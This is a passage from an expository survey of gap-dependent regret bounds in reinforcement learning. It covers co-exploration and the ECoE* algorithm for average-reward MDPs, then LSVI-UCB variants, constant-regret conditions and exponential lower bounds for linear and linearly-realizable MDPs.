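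Without the last constraint, which requires arrivals in a state to match departures, the learner could try "return" any number of times without adding regret and would soon know its mean exactly. Only the reward of leaving would remain uncertain, and the minimum regret would appear to be 1.4 ln T.

The constraint does not always raise regret this much. Boone and Maillard also look at bandits in which the learner loses a fixed amount of reward whenever it changes arms. The size of this loss does not affect K(M), because the learner can stay with an arm after switching to it and gather all its ln T observations in a few long visits. In example D, by contrast, every observation of "return" requires another departure from home.

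Boone and Maillard's proof could not use the assumption of Tirinzoni and colleagues that all optimal policies visit each state equally often. It instead counts how often the learner plays pairs that are optimal in M′ but have a positive gap in M. In M the count must stay small, because every such play adds regret. In M′ it must grow in proportion to T, because an optimal policy of M′ that could avoid these pairs forever would yield a policy that is optimal in both problems, which the definition of a confusing problem rules out. The count therefore distinguishes M from M′ whichever of the equally good routes the learner takes.

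### Revisiting every optimal region

Confusing problems agree with M on the optimal pairs, so the learner has to know those pairs very well. Boone and Maillard use the term "co-exploration" for the behaviour that ensures this. They prove that a consistent learner visits every optimal pair more often than any multiple of ln T if it can't rule out slightly higher rewards there.

Suppose two regions have the same optimal gain. If the reward in one were slightly higher, every optimal policy would have to use that region. Ruling this out takes a number of visits proportional to ln T divided by the divergence between the true and altered models. That divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the learner can never permanently stop visiting either region.

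This matters when the regions are far apart. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gives an example with two states. The agent can stay in either state for the same average reward, but earns no reward while moving between them. In the class of problems Boone considers, commuting between the states is never optimal, so there are no confusing problems and K(M) is zero. The learner must still go back and forth infinitely often, but the number of trips has to grow more slowly than ln T. UCRL2 and its successors make too many trips because they start a new phase at least every time a count doubles, which leads to at least order ln T trips.

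In Boone's remedy, the learner travels only when the least visited region has fewer visits than the square root of the current region's count. The counts then go from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, so the learner makes only three trips, compared with more than twenty if the counts doubled each time.

### Why the constant is hard to compute

An exploration plan has to provide enough evidence against every confusing problem, and there are infinitely many. Finding the best plan is harder than checking a given one, and Boone and Maillard proved that even checking is computationally hard in general. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which we must choose items of high total value without exceeding a weight limit. They arrange n small groups of states in a ring, one for each item, and each possible MDP corresponds to a choice of items. The MDP's gain reflects their total value, and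 its divergence from M reflects their total weight. The plan fails to rule out some confusing problem exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution, and no known algorithm solves all knapsack problems quickly.

The proof needs a class of MDPs in which each item is either fully included or excluded. The question is open when the set of possible MDPs is convex, as it is when the learner has no prior knowledge of rewards and transitions.

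### An algorithm that attains the constant

In May 2025 Boone showed that the lower bound is exact. His algorithm, ECoE*, has regret K(M) · ln T plus terms that grow more slowly, on every communicating problem with rewards of 0 or 1. It rests on another way to write the constant:

```
K(M) = inf over π of  (g* − gain of π) / (information that π collects per step)
```

The minimum is over all policies that give every action a positive probability, and information is the divergence against the confusing problem that is hardest to rule out. In example D, an agent that leaves home more often increases its loss and its information in the same proportion, so every such policy has the ratio (1/3)/0.130 ≈ 2.6. In larger problems, the policy with the smallest ratio is the best one for exploring.

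ECoE* estimates the MDP from its data and tests whether some confusing problem is still plausible, meaning that the evidence against it is below about ln t after t steps. If so, it takes one step with the exploring policy. Otherwise, it checks whether any optimal region has too few visits. If so, it also takes an exploring step, since repeated exploration eventually reaches that region. If neither condition holds, it plays optimal actions until it returns to the state where it started playing them.

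This plan has a serious flaw if the learner computes K and the optimal pairs directly from its estimates, because both jump at ties. In one of Boone's examples, two ways of behaving are equally good at θ = 0, but at other values of θ one is worse by an amount that depends on θ. K(M) is about 1.1 at the tie but close to 1/(2θ) for small positive θ, which is about 50 at θ = 0.01 and 500 at θ = 0.001. Estimates from random data almost never tie exactly, so a learner facing a true tie would estimate a tiny difference. It would then calculate that it needs a huge amount of exploration and can no longer move between the two regions without regret. Δ_min also jumps at ties, but UCB and StrongEuler never compute it, so the jump affects only their analysis.

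Boone therefore regularises the computation. The main step, which he calls levelling, turns near-ties into ties. If an action's estimated Bellman gap is below a threshold, levelling raises its estimated reward by that gap. For example, if the learner estimates two equally good regions at 0.52 and 0.50, levelling with a threshold of 0.05 puts both at 0.52. Treating a doubtful action as optimal is fairly safe, since the learner will keep playing it and will find out if it is worse. ECoE* also gives every action a minimum share in the exploring policy and adds a small penalty that makes the best plan unique. All these corrections shrink as the run goes on.

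### How long the limit takes

The theorem describes the limit of large T, and the threshold can make that limit very distant. Boone sets the threshold to 1/ln ln t. In example D, the gap of leaving is 1/3, and the threshold stays above 1/3 for the first 530 million steps. Until then, ECoE* treats leaving as optimal and chooses between its two actions at home with equal probability. It loses 1/9 per step on average, or about 59 million in total, compared with about 52 for K(M) · ln T at that point. For a gap of 0.1, the threshold would take roughly 10^9566 steps to fall low enough. A threshold that shrinks faster might work better, but the guarantee as stated allows delays of this size.

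ECoE* also isn't a practical program. Boone assumes an oracle solves the optimisation problem and tests for confusing problems, and he doesn't count the computation this takes. He believes a version with reasonable running time exists for small problems, but leaves it to future work.

Optimistic algorithms are easier to run, and *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) improves their behaviour late in a run. It starts from KL-UCRL, which measures plausibility by divergence and, like UCRL2, ends a phase when a count doubles. A learner that has made 100 round trips in example D and decides to check again would make about 100 more in a row, adding 33 to its regret. The next check would last twice as long. Boone and Gaujal instead end a phase after a much smaller relative increase, which shrinks towards zero over time, so bad phases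 become short and regret is of order ln T · ln ln T. This bound assumes that the learner knows which transitions are possible and that tiny changes in the rewards don't alter the set of actions with zero gap, so it excludes many problems with ties.

Boone and Maillard make two conjectures about regret at finite T, neither of which has been proved. The first is that MDPs have a positive correction of order ln ln T, caused by the trips between optimal regions, whereas the correction for bandits is negative. The second is that no algorithm can attain both K(M) · ln T on every problem and the best worst-case rate, although a single algorithm does both for bandits.

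## Do gaps still help when there are too many states to list?

All the regret bounds so far, with or without episodes, grow with the number of states S. If a state is a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, S is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. An agent never visits most of these states, and a table of visit counts doesn't help in a new state. Using the table better can't solve this, because every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order √(H³SAK). The agent can only do better if the problem has structure that makes experience in one state useful in others.

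### When the smallest gap is zero

With infinitely many states, Δ_min can be zero even if every state has a single best action. Suppose each episode lasts one step and starts in a state x drawn at random from (0, 1]. One action gives reward x and the other gives reward 0. The first is the only optimal action in every state, and the gap of the second is x. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, Δ_min is 0, and any bound that contains 1/Δ_min is infinite.

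Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, therefore define Δ_min as the infimum of the positive gaps, which is the largest number that none of them falls below, and assume that it is positive. This assumption is restrictive when there is a continuum of states. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. If the values of both actions change continuously with the car's position and each action is better somewhere, then the values are equal at some position in between. The positive gaps near that position are arbitrarily small, so Δ_min is zero.

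### Linear MDPs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, studied a structure that makes large problems learnable. In a linear MDP, the learner knows a feature vector φ(s, a) of d numbers for each state and action, and rewards and transitions are linear in these features:

```
r_h(s, a)      = φ(s, a) · θ_h
P_h(s' | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s')
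```

The learner doesn't know the d weights in θ_h or the d numbers in μ_h(s′) for each next state s′. The model is easiest to picture when the features are never negative and sum to 1. The problem then has d basic distributions over next states. With d = 2, for example, an action with features (0.7, 0.3) draws the next state from the first distribution with probability 0.7 and from the second with probability 0.3. A tabular MDP is also a linear MDP, with d = SA and a feature vector for each state-action pair that has a 1 in that pair's position and 0s elsewhere.

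Substituting the two lines into Bellman's equation shows that the action values of every policy π are linear too:

```
Q^π_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w_h,   where w_h = θ_h + Σ_s' μ_h(s') · V^π_{h+1}(s')
```

So the d entries of w_h determine the value of every action in every state at step h. The learner can estimate w_h without estimating μ_h, which may contain infinitely many unknown numbers. If only finitely many feature vectors occur, Q* takes finitely many values at each step, so Δ_min is positive even with infinitely many states.

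### Least squares instead of visit counts

The algorithm that Jin, Wang and colleagues analysed, LSVI-UCB, is optimistic and works backwards from the last step. For each past visit at step h, it takes the observed reward plus the current overestimate of the next state's value as a target. It then fits the weights w_h to these targets by least squares and adds a bonus:

```
Λ_h        = λ·I + Σ φφᵀ   (sum over past visits at step h)
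Q̄_h(s, a)  = φ(s, a)·w_h + β · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),   but at most H
```

The matrix Λ_h does the work of the visit counts. Jin, Wang and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ. In the tabular case, this is the number of visits to the pair plus λ, and the bonus has the familiar form β/√n. In general, an action can have many effective samples without a single visit. With d = 2 and λ = 1, suppose the learner has visited an action with features (1, 0) a hundred times and one with features (0, 1) four times. For an untried action with features (0.6, 0.8),

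```
φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ = 0.36/101 + 0.64/5 ≈ 0.132
```

which is worth about 7.6 samples. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second direction.

A tabular proof sums 1/n over all visits to all state-action pairs, which gives about SA ln K. For linear features with λ = 1, the corresponding sum of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ over n visits is at most 2d ln(1 + n), so the number of features d replaces the number of state-action pairs SA. LSVI-UCB needs a bonus multiplier β of order dH, and its worst-case regret is of order √(d³H⁴K), up to logarithms, for any number of states and actions.

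### Counting mistakes of each size

He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved the first logarithmic regret bound for LSVI-UCB. Fix a step h, and let N be the number of episodes in which the learner loses at least ε from that step on. Because it is optimistic, it overestimates its own policy by at least ε in each of them, so the overestimates sum to at least εN. Up to smaller terms, they are also at most the sum of the bonuses from step h to the end. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

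```
ε·N ≤ 2βH · √( 2dN · ln(1 + N) )   →   N ≤ about d³H⁴ · log / ε²
```

The next step is to group the gaps into bands, from Δ_min to 2Δ_min, from 2Δ_min to 4Δ_min, and so on. A mistake in the band that starts at ε adds at most 2ε to the regret, so the whole band adds about d³H⁴/ε. This amount halves from one band to the next, so all the bands together add at most twice the first band's contribution. Summing over the H steps gives regret of order d³H⁵/Δ_min, times logarithmic factors.

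This bound contains neither S nor A, but it is coarse-grained because Δ_min is its only gap. He and colleagues proved a similar bound of d²H⁵/Δ_min for another algorithm in linear mixture MDPs, whose transitions are a weighted combination of known models.

### Starting the analysis at the first mistake

LSVI-UCB++, from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022), has a better worst-case regret of order d√(H³K), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. It gives less weight to observations with a high estimated variance, and it updates its value estimates only after collecting substantially more data. Its multiplier β is of order √d instead of dH.

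Zhang, Zheng and Xue proved a gap-dependent bound for a slightly modified version of LSVI-UCB++. They assume that the learner knows the rewards. The expected regret is then at most a constant times

```
( d²H³/Δ_min + d⁶H⁵ ) · ( log(1 + dHK) )³
```

The proof looks at each episode only from its first mistake on. Before that point every gap is zero, so the regret equals the expected sum of V* − V^π at the states where the learner first takes a wrong action. Let L be the number of episodes with a mistake, and let X be the total overestimate at these first mistakes. Each of these overestimates is at least Δ_min. The later bonuses, together with the variances along the rest of the episode, limit X from above:

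```
Δ_min · L ≤ X ≤ C · d · √(H³L)  +  burn-in term
```

where C contains constants and logarithms. Without the burn-in term, this gives √L ≤ C·d·√(H³)/Δ_min, and then X ≤ C²·d²H³/Δ_min.

Tirinzoni and colleagues used the same kind of argument with the smallest policy gap, which can be far below Δ_min. The loss from the first mistake on is at least Δ_min. Each episode also counts only once, whereas He and colleagues count mistakes separately at each of the H steps.

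The usual bound on the sum of bonuses doesn't apply to the episodes with a mistake, because they are only part of the data. Zhang, Zheng and Xue build a substitute for Λ_h from these episodes alone. It contains less data, so its bonuses are at least as large as the real ones, and the usual bound applies to their sum.

The new bound has a large burn-in term. With d = 10, H = 10 and Δ_min = 0.1, and ignoring logarithms and constants, its gap term is only 10⁶ but its burn-in term is 10¹¹, while the older bound for LSVI-UCB is 10⁹. The new bound is smaller than the older one only if Δ_min is below about 1/d³, which is 0.001 here. At Δ_min = 0.1, it falls below the worst-case bound for its own algorithm only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

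### Two lower bounds and the third power of H

Zhang, Zheng and Xue also asked how much of the gap term is unavoidable. Their first lower bound applies to optimistic algorithms that fit values by least squares and always add a bonus of the form β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), such as LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++. If K is large enough, each such algorithm has expected regret at least of order d²H³/Δ_min on some linear MDP. The gap term in the regret bound for LSVI-UCB++ therefore can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

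The second lower bound holds for any algorithm. If K is at least (dH³/Δ_min²)², there is a linear MDP on which the expected regret is at least a constant times

```
d · H³ · ln K / Δ_min
```

An earlier lower bound, by He and colleagues, was only dH/Δ_min. In the example with d = 10, H = 10 and Δ_min = 0.1, the new bound applies from 10¹² episodes onward.

| Bound | Formula, without logarithms | d = 10, H = 10, Δ_min = 0.1 |
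|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB, upper | d³H⁵/Δ_min | 10⁹ |
| LSVI-UCB++, upper | d²H³/Δ_min + d⁶H⁵ | 10⁶ + 10¹¹ |
| Optimistic least squares, lower | d²H³/Δ_min | 10⁶ |
| Any algorithm, lower | dH³/Δ_min | 10⁵ |

The H³ is consistent with the tabular bound for MVP, which contains only H²/Δ, because that bound has one such term for every triple of state, action and step. If the transitions change with the step and every step has equally many wrong choices with equal gaps, summing over the H steps gives the third factor of H. In a linear MDP, the d features are the same at all steps but the weights are not, so the learner has to estimate dH unknown numbers, each of which adds about H²/Δ_min to the regret. The proof therefore spreads the hard choices over all directions and steps. Simchowitz and Jamieson got H² in their tabular lower bound because they put all the hard choices at step 1.

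The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of d. A rough count suggests that this factor comes from the size of the bonus. When β is of order √d, the bonus falls below the gap only after d times as many visits in each direction as a learner would need if it tested one direction at a time. It is unknown whether some other algorithm for linear MDPs avoids this factor.

### Constant regret with high probability

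In the bandit, regret can stay constant with probability 1 − δ while expected regret grows like ln K. For linear MDPs, *Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs* (Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition under which optimal play provides the exploration a learner needs. The condition, called UNISOFT (universally spanning optimal features), requires that at every step the feature vectors encountered in optimal play span the same space as the features of all choices that any policy can reach.

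In a simple one-step problem, an action's expected reward is the inner product of its features with θ = (0.9, 0.5). In state x the actions have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first is better by 0.4. In state y they have features (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the first is better by 0.5. If every episode starts in x, the optimal action gives no information about the second weight, so the learner has to keep testing the wrong action. If half of the episodes start in y, the learner can estimate the second weight by playing the optimal action there, which adds no regret.

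Under this condition, a learner that plays optimally in nearly all episodes collects data in every relevant direction, and all its bonuses shrink roughly like 1/√k after k episodes. Once their sum over an episode is small enough compared with Δ_min, the learner can't make a mistake any more. Papini and colleagues assume unique optimal actions and show that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the regret of LSVI-UCB is at most of order

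```
(d³H⁵/Δ_min) · log(dH²κ/δ),   with κ of order max( d³H⁴/λ₊² , d²H⁴/(Δ_min² λ₊³) )
```

for every K. Here κ bounds the last episode with a mistake, and λ₊ measures how often optimal play covers the direction that it covers least. In the example, λ₊ is 1/2 if half of the episodes start in y and 1/100 if one in a hundred does. The formula for κ then rises from 200 to 25 million.

Papini and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary for constant expected regret. If it fails, no algorithm can have both constant expected regret on that problem and sublinear regret on every problem with the same transitions but different reward weights. In a tabular MDP, the condition fails whenever the agent can reach a suboptimal action, because each state-action pair has its own feature direction. This agrees with the Lai–Robbins theorem.

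Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*, then obtained constant regret with high probability without this condition. In phase l, their algorithm, Cert-LSVI-UCB, estimates values to an accuracy of about 2^(−l) and discards actions that look clearly worse than the best one. Earlier analyses of such phases had to allow for errors in all of the roughly log K phases at once. Zhang, He and colleagues show that cutting the calculation off after a given phase changes the values only slightly, so the confidence in each phase no longer depends on K. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, regret is at most of order d³H⁵/Δ_min · log(1/δ), up to other logarithms, for all K at once.

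The two results don't conflict, because the necessary condition concerns expected regret. Turning the high-probability bound into a bound on expected regret requires δ of order 1/K, as in the bandit case, so log(1/δ) becomes log K.

A gap also protects against small errors in the linear model. Cert-LSVI-UCB keeps its guarantee if the rewards and transitions are linear up to an error of about Δ_min/(√d·H²), ignoring logarithms. For d = 9, H = 10 and Δ_min = 0.3, this error is about 0.001. LSVI-UCB's worst-case guarantee has an extra term proportional to the error times the number of steps.

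Zhang, Zheng and Xue compared LSVI-UCB++ with LSVI-UCB and Cert-LSVI-UCB on random linear MDPs over 20,000 episodes. LSVI-UCB++ had the lowest regret, which grew roughly logarithmically towards the end. In a second set of problems, its later regret fell as they raised Δ_min from 0.2 to 0.8. However, they multiplied the theoretical bonus of Cert-LSVI-UCB by 0.0004, so the ranking may depend on tuning. The problems had at most 10 states, so the experiment doesn't show how the algorithms behave when there are too many states to list.

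### When only Q* is linear

In a linear MDP, the action values of every policy are linear in the features. Assuming that only Q* is linear is much weaker. An agent would still need only d numbers per step to act optimally, and rough estimates of them would be enough if the gap were large, but learning a good policy can take exponentially many samples. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that for every algorithm, there is a problem with linear Q* and Δ_min of at least 1/24 on which it needs at least 2^(c·min(d, H)) samples, for some constant c > 0, to find a policy within 0.05 of the optimum with a probability of more than 10%.

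This also rules out low regret. With fewer samples, a policy picked at random from those the learner has played falls more than 0.05 short of optimal with probability about 90% or more. Expected regret is therefore at least about 0.045K until K is exponentially large.

The hard problems have m ordinary states, m actions and a terminal state, where m is about e^(d/288). For d = 10,000, m is about 10¹⁵. Wang and colleagues assign each action a vector of length 1 so that any two vectors are nearly at right angles, which is possible for exponentially many vectors in d dimensions. One secret action is optimal in every ordinary state, and it ends the episode with a positive reward. Any other action leads to the state with the same label with probability at most 1/2, and otherwise ends the episode.

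Before the last step, the rewards and transitions of every action except the secret one don't depend on which action is secret. The learner can therefore find the secret action only by happening to try it among the m actions, or by surviving to the last step, where all rewards depend on it. With H = 50, the learner survives that long less than once in 10¹⁴ episodes.

Least squares fails here because the targets include the value of the next state, which depends on the secret action. In a linear MDP, the expected value of the next state is linear in the features even if the learner's estimates for that state are wrong. The learner can therefore fit each step separately and correct its estimates as those for later steps improve. The hard problems lack this property because they have far more actions than features.

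The result also depends on how the learner collects data. With a simulator that can start in any state, a polynomial number of samples is enough under the same assumptions. The learner can begin at the last step, use the gap to identify the best actions there, and work backwards. In tabular problems, by contrast, a simulator makes little difference to the best known bounds. Wang and colleagues also get a polynomial bound without a simulator if no policy concentrates its loss in rarely visited states. They left open whether the problem stays exponentially hard when the number of actions is only polynomial.

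The property that makes linear MDPs learnable can also hold for classes of nonlinear functions. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Velegkas, Yang and Karbasi (2022) let the learner fit any given class of functions, provided that for every function V of the next state with values between 0 and H, the reward plus the expected value of V belongs to the class. With a positive Δ_min, regret is at most a polynomial in log T, H and the complexity of the class, divided by Δ_min. They measure complexity partly by the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which the values at earlier pairs never determine the value at the next. This dimension is at most SA for a table and d, up to a logarithmic factor, for linear functions. Their algorithm also changes its policy only about log T times, whereas LSVI-UCB recalculates it in every episode.
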